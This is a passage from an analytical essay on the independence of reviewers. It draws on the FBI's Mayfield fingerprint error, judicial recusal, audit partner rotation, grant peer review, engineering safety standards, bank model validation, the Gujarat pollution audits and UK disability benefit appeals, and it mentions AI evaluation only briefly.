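The FBI also convened a panel of outside fingerprint experts, who said that knowledge of Green's conclusion had "tainted" the later checks. The Inspector General did not find enough evidence that the verification procedure had contributed to the error, partly because Kenneth Moses, an independent expert appointed by the court, had also matched the print to Mayfield. Moses was under no pressure to agree with colleagues at the FBI, but he knew the FBI's answer. He later said that his mind "shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification" once he had found eight matching details. His mistake is good evidence against the theory that Massey was afraid to disagree, but much weaker evidence that knowing the earlier answer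 did no harm.

The Inspector General put more weight on two other causes. The two men's prints were unusually similar, with as many as ten details in the same arrangement. Green also reasoned backwards from Mayfield's print and saw features in the blurry Madrid print that were not there. Five of the 15 details he charted matched nothing on Daoud's finger, and there was no sign that he had noticed them before he saw Mayfield's print. So the best-documented bias in the case came from looking at Mayfield's print too early.

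There were still reasons to worry about verification, because verifiers almost never disagreed with the first examiner. Wieners had been unit chief since 2001 and had never had to settle such a disagreement, although his unit had made thousands of identifications in that time.

### What the FBI changed

Before the error, an examiner could choose a verifier and discuss the case with him. If the verifier declined to confirm the match, a supervisor could appoint another one without recording it. By the time of the Inspector General's follow-up, *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011), supervisors chose the verifiers, who had to do a full examination on unmarked photographs and record their reasoning. But in ordinary cases the verifier still received the first examiner's notes and knew the conclusion.

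The FBI also introduced blind verification, in which the second examiner does not know what the first one decided. It requires this when a case depends on a single print, because that is when a mistake is most likely to do damage. The blind verifier comes from a different team, to reduce the chance of having overheard anything. The verifier also works from photographs, because a search screen would show that the computer had suggested the candidate. If an examiner matches a single print to someone, the print gets an ordinary verification as well as a blind one. The examiners the Inspector General interviewed said they could not guess the original conclusion from what they received.

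This was less than reviewers had proposed. FBI review teams wanted a blind check with decoy prints in every laboratory report, and the Inspector General recommended putting non-matching decoys into a small share of verifications, so that no verifier could assume a colleague had found a match. Wieners and several examiners tried to make decoys and found it difficult and slow. Part of the problem, as one of the Inspector General's consultants had foreseen, was that a decoy must be hard to tell from a real match, and such near-matches are rare.

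Disagreements caused another difficulty, because the first examiner may talk the verifier into agreeing if the laboratory treats a refusal as a conflict for the two to resolve. The Inspector General therefore suggested giving disputed prints to new examiners. The FBI continued to have the two examiners exchange and discuss their work before a supervisor steps in. Officials said they did not treat disagreement as an error, and every examiner interviewed in the follow-up had had at least a few disagreements. That is an encouraging change from 2004, although it doesn't show how often the dissenter was right.

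### Experiments on knowing the earlier answer

In the best-known experiment, Itiel Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron (2006) showed each of five experienced examiners a pair of prints that he or she had judged to be a match in a real case about five years earlier. The examiners did not recognise the prints, and were told that they were the pair the FBI had wrongly matched to Mayfield. The researchers asked them to ignore this and judge only the prints. Three now said that the prints did not match, one could not decide, and one again said that they did.

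A short article on the study, *Does Contextual Information Affect Expert Opinions?* (2006), concluded that examiners using the standard method are vulnerable to misleading context. That is plausible, but the study tested only five people and had no comparison group who looked again without hearing a story. The story was also extreme, since a verifier normally hears that a colleague found a match, not that the print is at the centre of a famous mistake.

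Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009), in *Testing for Potential Contextual Bias Effects During the Verification Stage*, tested conditions closer to ordinary verification. They divided fingerprint specialists into a control group that received no context, a second group that saw a report with conclusions, and a third that heard conclusions and case details from a well-known expert who pretended the case was his. They later ran a similar experiment on laypeople.

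Contrary to expectation, the specialists who received the earlier answers gave fewer definite conclusions than the control group, and also fewer wrong ones. The laypeople were more easily led and tended to repeat wrong answers. The specialists may have suspected a test, and they had the Mayfield case to remind them of the danger of following an earlier answer. But a more cautious examiner, who calls more prints inconclusive, will miss some true matches.

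Both experiments show that what examiners hear about an earlier conclusion can change their own, which is enough to make a second opinion less independent. But neither shows experienced examiners copying a colleague's false match, and the evidence that blind verification prevents wrong identifications by experts is weaker than the fame of the Mayfield case suggests.

Other research helps explain why effects can look small. *Putting Bias Into Context* distinguishes between two ways case information may affect people's judgments. It may change how well they tell matching prints from non-matching ones, or how readily they say "match". In one experiment, information about more serious crimes made people say "match" more often but had little effect on their ability to tell the pairs apart. In a second, familiar information did affect accuracy. Saying "match" more readily is still a problem in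 verification, where the main purpose is to stop false matches.

Evidence line-ups may also take less work than full blind verification. In a line-up, the examiner compares the crime-scene print with several people's prints and does not know which person is the suspect. Experiments with novices in *Practical Solutions to Forensic Contextual Bias* suggest that using line-ups only at the verification stage would still reduce incorrect matches. But somebody has to find suitable prints for the line-up, and the FBI had much the same problem with decoys.

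Most blind checks will find no errors. After the Mayfield error, the FBI had new examiners recheck 16 earlier matches from digital images without knowing the original conclusions, and they confirmed all 16. That sample is too small to estimate an error rate, but if false matches are rare, a laboratory must do many blind checks to catch one. This supports the FBI's decision to concentrate on single prints.

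### Whether reviewers can do without the makers' knowledge

One objection to all these limits is that the makers know the case best. A reviewer who can't talk to them may misread a note or repeat a test that already failed. Some reviews also can't be done blind. An examiner can compare two fingerprints, and a tester can probe an AI model, without knowing what anyone concluded before, but an appeals officer has to know the earlier conclusion because the taxpayer is appealing against it.

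The usual solution is for reviewers to get information from the decision's makers in a form that others can check. Under the tax rule, both sides are present or the taxpayer gets a copy of any written comments. Written questions and answers are slower than a call, but they make remarks about whether somebody seemed honest less likely. If a call is unavoidable, the reviewer can keep a log of who said what.

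Another method is to have reviewers record a first judgement before they hear from the makers. Similarly, the FBI now requires examiners to mark the features of a crime-scene print before they look at a suspect's print, and to record on a second photograph anything they notice later. *Sequential Unmasking*, a proposal that came out of a 2007 meeting on DNA testing, would have analysts interpret the DNA sample from the crime scene before learning the suspect's profile.

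The reviewer can still change her mind, and sometimes she should, because the makers may explain something she had misunderstood. But anyone can then see her first opinion and ask why she changed it. This seems the best compromise in most cases, since it lets her learn from the makers and adds little more than some paperwork. However, the Inspector General warned that the FBI's fingerprint unit would need more staff or fewer cases to keep fuller records.

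A log or a first judgement is useful only if somebody reads it. A taxpayer has good reason to study the examiner's comments and dispute them. When an organisation reviews its own decision, there is often no opposing party to do this, so it has to assign someone outside the team that made the decision to compare the reviewer's first judgement with the final one.

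## Reviewers who know the people involved

The benefits regulation lets a close friend of the claims examiner decide the appeal, but many other rulebooks apply some form of the acquaintance test. It covers a reviewer's ties to the people who made the decision and to those who have something to gain or lose from it. The main worry is that reviewers will place too much trust in people they know (the familiarity threat), but the test can also cover reviewers who dislike someone they know well.

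Independence rules need a cut-off for personal ties, because in most professions nearly every potential reviewer knows someone involved in the decision. The tie may be that of a relative, close friend, co-author, former colleague or someone who merely works in the same small field, and rulebooks differ on which of these disqualify a reviewer.

### Relatives and friends of federal judges

Section 455 of the U.S. Code's *Title 28—Judiciary and Judicial Procedure* specifies which relatives it covers but leaves friends to a general standard. Under subsection (b), a judge must withdraw if a relative is a party to the case, is acting as a lawyer in it, is likely to be an important witness, or has an interest that the outcome could substantially affect. The rule covers relatives of the judge or the judge's spouse within the "third degree", and those relatives' spouses.

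Lawyers find the degree by counting the steps up the family tree to a common ancestor and back down. A sister is two steps away, a niece three, and a first cousin four. A judge therefore can't hear a case argued by the husband of his wife's niece, even if they have met only once, but the list doesn't stop him from hearing one argued by a first cousin he grew up with.

The list does not include friends, and it covers former colleagues only narrowly. A judge must withdraw if a lawyer he used to practise with worked on the dispute during that time. Other ties fall under subsection (a), which requires judges to withdraw from any proceeding in which their "impartiality might reasonably be questioned". The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia (2016) described this as the catch-all half of the law. A favourite cousin or a best friend could disqualify the judge under it,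 but someone has to assess how close they are to the judge.

The parties can't waive a ground for disqualification on the list, but if the only problem arises under subsection (a), they can keep the judge once he has disclosed the relationship on the record. Allowing this waiver is reasonable for friendships, which vary so much, although a lawyer who appears before the same judge every month may find it awkward to refuse.

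### Justice Scalia's hunting trip

The best-known dispute over a judge's friendship concerned Justice Antonin Scalia and Vice President Dick Cheney. Cheney had headed a White House task force on energy policy, and the Sierra Club and Judicial Watch sued for access to its records. Two lower courts ordered him to turn over documents showing who had met with the task force. According to the Los Angeles Times (2004), the Supreme Court voted in mid-December 2003 to take up Cheney's appeal, and Cheney and Scalia went duck hunting on 5 January. After the newspaper disclosed the trip, the Sierra Club asked Scalia to withdraw.

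Scalia (2004) refused to step aside in *Cheney v. U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia*, although the Vice President was his friend. In his 21-page memorandum, as Lane (2004) reported in the Washington Post, Scalia accepted that a justice should step aside when a friend's "personal fortune or the personal freedom" is at issue. He argued that friendship had traditionally not been a reason to do so when the case concerned the friend's official acts. On this view, Scalia would have had to step aside if Cheney had faced prison or a ruinous private lawsuit, but he could decide whether the Vice President's office had to hand over papers.

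Scalia relied partly on history. Justices have often had friends in government, and had never had to sit out cases that named those friends in their official roles. He also pointed out that nobody can replace a missing Supreme Court justice, so the remaining eight might split evenly and leave the question unresolved. (Courts have a related "rule of necessity" for cases in which every available judge has a conflict.)

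The Sierra Club's lawyers argued that Scalia had to withdraw to avoid "an appearance of impropriety" and restore public confidence in the Court. They did not need to prove that he favoured Cheney, because section 455(a) depends on whether a reasonable person might question a judge's impartiality. In *Ducking Recusal*, Riffle argues that Scalia misapplied this standard and still followed an older principle, the "duty to sit", under which judges should stay on a case unless the reason to leave is clear. Riffle thinks this disregarded Congress's plain intent for the recusal law.

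The law professor Michael Dorf was more sympathetic. In *Justice Scalia's Persuasive But Elitist Response to the Duck Hunting Controversy* (2004), he endorsed the memorandum's central argument that anyone who trusted Scalia to be impartial about a friend would have no good reason to change their mind because the two went hunting. This is a good answer to people who objected only to the trip, but a poor one to people who doubt that anyone can be impartial about a close friend, or who learned from the trip how close these two were.

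Scalia's distinction works well when the official is named only as a formality. A company that challenges a pollution rule may have to sue the head of the environment agency, who might barely remember signing it. The Cheney case was harder because it concerned a task force that Cheney had run, and he was up for re-election that year. Under Scalia's test, a friend's reputation and ambitions don't count, even though they can matter to the friend as much as money. The Court sent the case back to the lower court by seven votes to two, so Scalia's vote did not decide the outcome.

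The distinction would also be hard to use outside the courts, because most reviewers judge what people did in their jobs. The finance chief in the Independence Standards Board's example prepares the company's accounts in his official role, yet his friendship with the auditor can still destroy the auditor's independence. If friendship mattered only when someone's private fortune or freedom was at stake, the acquaintance test would rarely apply to an audit or an internal appeal. Most organisations can also find another reviewer, which the Supreme Court cannot.

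### Rotating audit partners

Auditors and their clients often start as strangers and get to know each other through the work. A partner who has dealt with the same finance team for a decade may stop asking for proof of things the team has always got right. To address this, US law limits how long individual partners can work on a public company's audit, though their firm can stay. Under section 203 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the partner who leads the audit and the partner who reviews it must leave after five consecutive years, and SEC rules bar them from returning for another five.

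A time limit avoids arguments about who is friends with whom, but it is a crude measure of familiarity. Unless some other rule applies, an audit partner who becomes friends with the finance chief in the first summer can stay for the full five years, and one who never gets on with him must still leave at that point.

Some research supports the worry behind rotation. In *Audit Partner Tenure and Audit Quality* (2006), Carey and Simnett studied Australian companies from before rotation was compulsory there. Partners who had served a company for a long time were less likely to warn that it might not survive. But they found no link between long service and unusual accruals, the accounting estimates that managers can use to make profits look better.

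In *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (2014), Lennox, Wu and Zhang used unusually direct evidence from China, data on the corrections that auditors made to companies' accounts before publication. Auditors made corrections more often in a new partner's first year, which suggests that new partners notice errors their predecessors missed. They also made corrections more often in the departing partner's last year. The departing partner knew the client as well as ever, so the increase was probably because he expected his successor to look closely at his work.

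American results are less encouraging. *Audit Partner Rotation and Financial Reporting Quality* (Litt, Sharma and colleagues, 2014) found that companies' financial reports were of lower quality in the first two years under a new partner than in the last two under the old one, which fits the common complaint that a new partner takes time to learn the business. *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2021) used the audit regulator's data on a large number of US companies. On average, it found no decline in audit quality as partners stayed longer, and little sign that a new partner improved it. Audit teams did work more hours for lower fees early in a partner's term.

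Gipper and colleagues' findings don't prove that familiarity is harmless, because the partners they studied knew they would have to leave after five years. Audit quality might fall in the tenth or fifteenth year if the law allowed partners to stay that long. Researchers also have to infer audit quality from indirect signs, such as later corrections to the accounts, which miss errors that nobody finds. Still, there is little evidence for a limit of exactly five years, and some evidence that changing partners has a downside.

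### What NIH reviewers know about applicants they cite

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, asks committees of scientists to score grant applications. Its conflict rules bar an applicant's co-authors, advisers, former students and colleagues from discussing the application or voting on it. For past collaborators, the federal regulation on NIH review generally covers the previous three years. The rules do not exclude someone who simply works on the same subject and has read the applicant's papers.

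The economist Danielle Li studied this permitted kind of closeness in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017) and concluded that reviewers are both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area. An earlier draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), describes the method in detail. It covers 93,558 applications and counts a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

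A simple comparison would be misleading, because good scientists get more citations and also write better applications. Li therefore made use of a difference between the committees' permanent members, who serve four-year terms, and their temporary members, who come in as needed. The two groups have similar scientific records, but permanent members have more influence. A permanent member usually gives the first assessment of eight to ten applications per meeting, and a temporary member one or two. Suppose two applicants come before the same meeting, one cited by two permanent members and the other by two temporary members. The applicants are probably about equally good, but the reviewers who cited the first have more influence.

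Li also needed to know how good the rejected projects were. Applicants for these grants often submit research that is almost finished, and publish it whether or not they get the money. She matched the titles of applications to papers that the applicants published too soon for the grant to have paid for them, then counted how often other researchers cited those papers.

In the draft, each additional permanent committee member who had cited an applicant raised the chance of funding by 0.7 percentage points, from an average of 21.4 per cent. Li attributed about 0.5 points of this to bias, which is roughly the effect of improving the application by a quarter of a standard deviation. But committees also responded over 50 per cent more strongly to differences in quality when a permanent member knew the applicant's work. A weak application could therefore do worse in front of a reviewer who knew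 the applicant's work, because that reviewer was better able to recognise its weakness.

To weigh the two effects, Li simulated committees treating these applicants as if no permanent member had cited them. In the simulation, about 2.7 per cent of the funding decisions changed, and the funded projects produced two to three per cent fewer papers and citations. In the published article, which is worded a little more cautiously than the draft, Li concludes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias.

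This is the best evidence that excluding knowledgeable reviewers does harm, but the harm is small and depends on treating citations as a measure of quality. Scientists in a close-knit field may cite each other for the same reasons that they fund each other. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li also said that a field that looks like an "old boys club" may put off students from minorities or rural institutions, whose absence would not show up in the data.

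The study also can't show whether NIH should let friends and co-authors review each other, because NIH rules had already removed co-authors and colleagues from the decisions Li examined, and a reviewer can cite someone for years without knowing them personally.

Reviewers who know the subject well are sometimes less generous. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned evaluators to grant proposals at a research university and found that evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise, perhaps because they saw more of the flaws. A rule that excluded specialists to prevent favouritism would therefore sometimes remove the harshest critics.

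### Co-authors of co-authors

Several studies have looked at closer ties than Li could. Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review*, summarise a well-known Swedish study in which reviewers for a medical fellowship gave applicants from their own institution an extra 0.22 points on a four-point scale. Later studies of Korean grants and Italian academic promotions also found favouritism. But in all these cases the reviewers had to predict how well somebody would do, so a reviewer who knew the applicant might have had useful private information.

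Teplitskiy and colleagues instead examined reviews of finished work, where the manuscript should contain everything a reviewer needs. They obtained the files on 7,981 neuroscience papers submitted to the journal PLOS ONE in 2011 and 2012. The journal shows reviewers the authors' names. It asks them only whether the science is valid and has no limit on how many papers it can publish, so they gain little by helping a friend or blocking a rival.

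The researchers measured how far each reviewer was from the paper's nearest author in the network of people who had published together. A former co-author is one step away, a co-author of a co-author is two, and everyone else is three or more. On a scale from 1 (reject) to 4 (accept), reviewers gave about 0.11 points more for each step closer, so a former co-author would give a paper roughly 0.22 points more than a reviewer three or more steps away. This modest difference could matter for a borderline paper.

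Favouritism towards friends can't easily explain the whole pattern, because reviewers two steps away, who may never have met the authors, were also more favourable than those further out. Teplitskiy and colleagues think the main cause is that scientists who are close in the network tend to belong to the same "school of thought" and share views about which methods are sound. For example, a neuroscientist who studies single neurons may doubt work that models whole networks of them.

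The study did not measure the true quality of the papers, so the close reviewers may have been too kind or the distant ones too harsh. If the bias comes from a shared school of thought, excluding an author's former co-authors will not remove it, because their replacements may hold the same views. The researchers recommend choosing reviewers from different parts of the network.

### Drawing the line in a small field

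Suppose only 30 people can properly assess a certain kind of brain scan, and most of them have worked with each other or with each other's students. A hospital reviewing a disputed diagnosis could exclude everyone within two steps of the doctor who made it, but it might then have to ask a general radiologist, who would miss things that any of the 30 would see. AI evaluation has a similar difficulty, because many evaluators share friends and former employers with the people who build the systems.

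The research doesn't identify a natural cut-off. In the PLOS ONE data, scores fell gradually with distance, and nobody seems to have tested whether three years is the right wait after a collaboration. But the research suggests that different ties need different treatment. Li's results are a good reason not to exclude people just because they know the subject and the applicant's work. They don't justify using relatives, close friends or current collaborators as reviewers. Those reviewers may have a personal reason to be kind, and the hospital can often find someone else in the field who knows the subject.

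When a tie falls in between, such as a shared employer ten years ago, disclosing it and adding a second reviewer seems better than excluding the first. The hospital could ask one of the 30 specialists, someone who trained in a rival laboratory, to read the scan separately. If the two disagree, the hospital at least learns that the answer may depend on where a specialist trained. If all 30 are too close, the general radiologist can still question the specialist's reasoning, even if she could not have produced it herself.

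The hospital can look up co-authors in a publication database and former employers on a CV, but it will usually learn about a friendship only if the reviewer mentions it. It should therefore ask every reviewer about friendships before sending out the scan.

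## Reviewers who work for, or are paid by, the decision's makers

Suppose the hospital with the disputed brain scan finds a radiologist who had no part in the diagnosis, never advised on it and has never met the doctor who made it. She passes the participation, consultation and acquaintance tests. But she is a freelancer who earns a third of her income from this hospital, and the doctor's department decides who gets the work. If she reports that the doctor was wrong, the department may stop hiring her.

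The subordination test is meant to exclude reviewers who depend on the people whose decision they review. It is easiest to apply to employees, whose managers can promote or dismiss them, but people outside an organisation can depend on it just as much. An accounting firm wants to keep its client next year. A researcher may need a company's data for her next paper, and an outside evaluator may be able to test an AI model only for as long as the developer allows it. Nobody has to threaten these reviewers, because they can work out for themselves what they might lose by writing a harsh report.

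A strict version of the test would rule out all internal review, because everyone in an organisation ultimately answers to the same people. Many rulebooks instead set a minimum distance between reviewers and makers. In safety engineering, that distance depends on how much harm a mistake could do.

### Grades of independence in engineering

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that shuts a valve when the pressure in a chemical reactor gets too high. It requires a functional safety assessment, in which someone judges whether the system will make the plant safe enough. The standard defines three grades of independence for the assessor:

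- An independent person did not work on the stage of the project under assessment and has no direct responsibility for it.
- An independent department is separate from the departments that did the work.
- An independent organisation is separate from the organisations that did the work, in its management and its other resources.

An independent person can share a manager with the designers, so this grade is little more than a participation test. The other two grades add a version of the subordination test.

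The required grade depends on the highest safety integrity level (SIL) that the system needs, according to *Functional Safety Assessments*, a guide from Yokogawa, which makes industrial control systems. The levels measure reliability. Among safety systems that rarely have to act, a SIL 1 system must fail less than one time in ten when the plant needs it, and a SIL 4 system less than one time in 10,000. Engineers choose a higher level when more depends on the system working.

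| Level | Minimum independence of the assessor |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Independent person |
| SIL 2 | Independent person, or a department in harder cases |
| SIL 3 | Independent department, or an organisation in harder cases |
| SIL 4 | Independent organisation |

Cases are harder when the company has little experience with similar designs, or when the design or technology is unusually complex or new. For some other stages of a project, such as the analysis of what could go wrong, the required grade of independence depends directly on the likely consequences. An independent person is enough if the worst outcome is a minor injury, but an independent organisation is required if an accident could kill very many people.

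An "independent organisation" can belong to the same company as the developers. Omron's *Is there any correlation between the level of independence required*, a support article from another automation company, cites a note in the standard under which a company's own skilled assessment unit may qualify if its management and resources are separate from those of the development side. A small company may need to hire an outsider even to find an independent person.

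The grades describe how an assessor's organisation relates to the designers', but they don't seem to specify who pays the assessor. A three-person consultancy that gets most of its income from one valve manufacturer could count as an independent organisation when it assesses that manufacturer's work. Its staff may be more worried about displeasing the manufacturer than staff in a well-protected internal unit would be.

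ISO 26262, the equivalent standard for cars, looks more closely at the chain of command. It requires "confirmation measures", which are checks on whether the safety work is sound, and as the car-industry site 42how explains, these need an independent reviewer. The standard has four grades:

- I0: the check is only a recommendation, but if the company does it, someone other than the author of the work must carry it out.
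- I1: the check is compulsory, and someone other than the author must carry it out.
- I2: the reviewer must also come from outside the author's team and have a different direct superior.
- I3: the reviewer must be independent of the author's department in management, resources and release authority, meaning the power to decide that the product can ship.

Suppose an engineer writes the software that controls a car's steering. The colleague at the next desk could do an I1 review, and an engineer with a different manager could do an I2 review. That second reviewer could not do an I3 review, though, if both managers work for a department head who has to get the software out by June.

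The required grade of independence rises with the hazard, which ISO 26262 rates from A to D by how badly people could be hurt, how often the dangerous situation arises and whether the driver could still control the car. The overall safety assessment has no requirement at level A, and its grades are I0 at level B, I2 at C and I3 at D.

Reviews of the hazard analysis itself are an exception and need I3 at every level. This makes sense because the hazard analysis determines the level. If a friendly colleague could approve a finding that faulty steering is only a level A hazard, the project would avoid most of the later independent checks.

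Requiring more independence only where the hazard is greater also keeps costs down, since distant reviewers are expensive and take time to learn the system. But the exact level of independence required for each level of hazard seems to be based on the judgement of the engineers who wrote the standards rather than on experiments testing which reviewers find more faults.

### Model validation in banks

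Banks use mathematical models to estimate, for example, how many borrowers will fail to repay their mortgages. An overly optimistic model lets a bank lend more, so the people who build and use it may not want to find its flaws. From 2011, the main US guidance on checking these models was SR 11-7, a Federal Reserve letter that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued at the same time.

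SR 11-7 called for a model's validators to have no stake in whether it passed and, generally, not to be the people who built or used it. The condition about stakes goes further than the engineering grades, because it would exclude a validator in a separate department whose bonus depended on mortgage-lending profits.

SR 11-7 treated separate reporting lines as helpful, but told banks to judge independence by "actions and outcomes". Developers could do some of the validation work if an independent party reviewed it critically. The aim was "effective challenge", which depended on the validators' incentives, competence and influence. A separate reporting line achieves very little if a validator finds that a model underestimates defaults when house prices fall and the lending department can go on using it anyway.

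This describes what matters better than an organisation chart does, but it's harder for an outsider to check. A bank supervisor could count how many models the validators had rejected, but a low count might mean either that the bank builds good models or that its validators are timid.

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with joint guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) also supersedes a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering. The agencies withdrew older instructions to bank examiners as well, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says the new guidance is likely to matter most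 to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

The new guidance probably keeps the principle of independent review, since a summary of the FDIC's *Interagency Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) lists "effective independent challenge" among its main points. But supervisors will not criticise a bank just for departing from the guidance. KPMG's *Model Risk Management Revised Interagency Guidance* (2026) explains that they will criticise a bank when poor risk management is linked to unsafe or unsound practices or to a breach of the law. They would therefore not criticise a bank only because its validators report to the head of lending.

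The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI but covers other AI models (Patomak, *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, 2026). For example, it covers a neural network that scores loan applications but not a chatbot that drafts the letters to applicants. KPMG reports that the agencies plan to ask for information on AI models, including the excluded types.

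### The Gujarat pollution audits

The best experiment on paying reviewers comes from environmental auditing in the Indian state of Gujarat. Many industrial plants there had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report the results to the state regulator. The plants chose the auditors and paid them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years. They worked with the regulator and 473 plants, and randomly selected about half of the plants for the new system. The rest continued to hire their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

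- The plants no longer chose their auditors, who were assigned to them at random.
- The auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of payment from the plant.
- Independent technical staff went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements, a procedure called a back-check.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if the back-checks showed that their readings were accurate.

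The researchers also had independent measurements from plants under the old system, so they could check the ordinary audits. Auditors hired by the plants reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the dust and soot from chimneys, but the independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that many auditors made up passing numbers.

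Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. The plants then reduced their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the plants that had polluted the most before, which probably had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme cases.

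Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time, and these firms reported more truthfully at the plants where the client had not chosen them. This makes it unlikely that the new system simply attracted more honest people.

But the experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Back-checks alone might have been enough, since an auditor who expects someone to repeat his measurements has a reason to be truthful even if the plant pays him. The size of the fee may also have mattered, because plants that want only a passing certificate will look for the cheapest auditor, who may not be paid enough to take real measurements. To separate these effects, the researchers would have needed more groups of plants, such as one with central payment but no back-checks.

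The study shows that a package including random assignment, central payment and back-checks can make a largely corrupt system much more honest. Citing it as proof that reviewers shouldn't be paid by those they review therefore claims too much, but the evidence is still stronger than what supports most independence rules.

It is also unclear how well the package would work in other fields. A technician can return to a chimney within weeks and take the same reading, so the researchers could identify a false report and reward an accurate one. When an auditor judges that a bank's loan losses look reasonable, nobody can confirm that judgement for years. Bank auditors could still be randomly assigned and centrally paid, but it would be hard to pay them for accuracy.

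### Reconsideration and appeal in UK disability benefits

If depending on a decision's makers biases reviewers, an outside body should overturn more decisions than an internal one. This seems at first to be the case with Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a benefit that helps people in England and Wales with the extra costs of disability.

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) decides who gets PIP. A claimant who disagrees must first ask for a mandatory reconsideration, in which the DWP looks at its decision again. The reviewing official is normally not the one who made the decision, but also works for the DWP. A claimant who still disagrees can appeal to a tribunal, whose members don't work for the DWP.

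DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026), statistics published in June, follows 3.6 million initial decisions that the Department made after an assessment between January 2021 and December 2025. Claimants asked for a reconsideration of about 20 per cent of them and appealed 7 per cent. The table converts the outcomes into approximate numbers for every 1,000 initial decisions:

| Stage | Share changed | Changed per 1,000 initial decisions |
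|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reconsideration | 16% of those completed | About 30 |
| DWP gives way after the claimant appeals, before any hearing | 19% of appeals | About 13 |
| Tribunal hearing | 65% of decisions heard | About 30 |

UK Parliament's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026), a more recent House of Lords answer, confirms the last figure. Tribunals overturned 3 per cent of initial decisions at a hearing between April 2021 and March 2026.

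The tribunal changes decisions at four times the Department's rate at reconsideration, but it hears far fewer cases, so each stage corrects roughly the same number of decisions. The 65 per cent and 3 per cent figures are both correct, but someone who wants to show that the Department can't review itself will quote the first, and a minister will prefer the second.

The Department and the tribunal see different cases, so the gap between 16 and 65 per cent doesn't measure the effect of independence. Only about a third of completed reconsiderations lead to an appeal, and claimants with strong evidence or a good adviser are probably more likely to continue, which raises the tribunal's rate. But the Department has already corrected some of its clearest mistakes at reconsideration, and it gives way in another fifth of the appeals before a hearing. This lowers the tribunal's rate by removing cases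 that claimants would easily have won. The figures don't show which effect is larger, so the gap could overstate or understate the difference that independence makes.

The two rates also measure slightly different things. The tribunal figure covers decisions revised in the claimant's favour, while the reconsideration figure covers any change to the award.

The tribunal may also know more. It can question the claimant in person, and she may bring a doctor's letter that the Department never saw. The Department's own history suggests that this matters a great deal. In 2019 it began to contact claimants during reconsideration to ask for further evidence. The share of all reconsiderations that changed an award then rose from 23 per cent in January to 39 per cent in December. The reviewers still worked for the Department, so better evidence probably explains most of that increase. (The share has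 since fallen to 26 per cent in the quarter to April 2026. It is higher than the 16 per cent in the table because it includes other kinds of decision.)

How often internal reviewers change decisions also varies between agencies. Scotland has replaced PIP with its own benefit, Adult Disability Payment, whose internal "redeterminations" change decisions more often than PIP reconsiderations do. One of the questions behind the Scottish Commission on Social Security's *Literature Review Decision making for Adult Disability Payment* (2026) was why. Both sets of reviewers work for the body that made the decision, so that can't explain the difference between them.

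When the Department reviews an existing award and the claimant disputes the result, it changes 28 per cent of these decisions at reconsideration. It concedes 45 per cent of the subsequent appeals before a hearing. New evidence may account for some of these reversals. But officials may also look harder at a decision when they know that a tribunal will see it, much as the departing audit partners in China corrected more errors before a successor arrived. If so, outside appeal improves internal review as well as correcting its mistakes.

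A fairer comparison would send a random sample of reconsidered decisions to the tribunal, including those that claimants had accepted. If the tribunal, working from the same evidence, overturned far more of them than the Department had, that would be good evidence that the Department's reviewers were too loyal to its decisions. The tribunals would currently struggle with the extra work. The Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026) reports that they received 55 per cent more social security and child support appeals in April to June 2026 than a year earlier, and that open cases had risen by 63 per cent.

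## The arguments for independence rules and the objections to them

Fair comparisons between internal and outside reviewers are rare, so supporters of independence rules rely heavily on argument. They claim that ties to the decision-maker bias a reviewer's judgement, that a separate reviewer catches faults the decision-maker missed, and that people may reasonably refuse to accept a verdict from someone with a stake in it. A rule can succeed on one of these grounds and fail on another. For example, an unbiased reviewer may still miss everything the decision-maker missed.

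### Ties bias reviewers

The argument from bias has three premises:

- Ties to a decision or its makers distort a reviewer's judgement.
- Reviewers can't remove the distortion by trying to be fair.
- Excluding people with ties removes more error than it adds.

Telling reviewers to be objective would be enough if they could correct for their own ties. Three experiments in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested whether ties distort judgement, and two of them also tested whether people can correct for the effect.

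In one experiment, 139 auditors from one of the four largest US accounting firms read five accounting problems that the rules did not clearly settle. (Nine later withdrew their answers.) Half read that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and the others read that they were working for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounting 29 per cent of the time and the second group 21 per cent. A difference this large would arise by chance about four times in 100.

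That gap is modest, but it came from a line or two of text about an imaginary client, and the auditors had reasons to be careful. The consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice. But the problems had no agreed answers, so the experiment can't show which group was closer to the truth. The auditors who were thinking about an investor may have been too strict.

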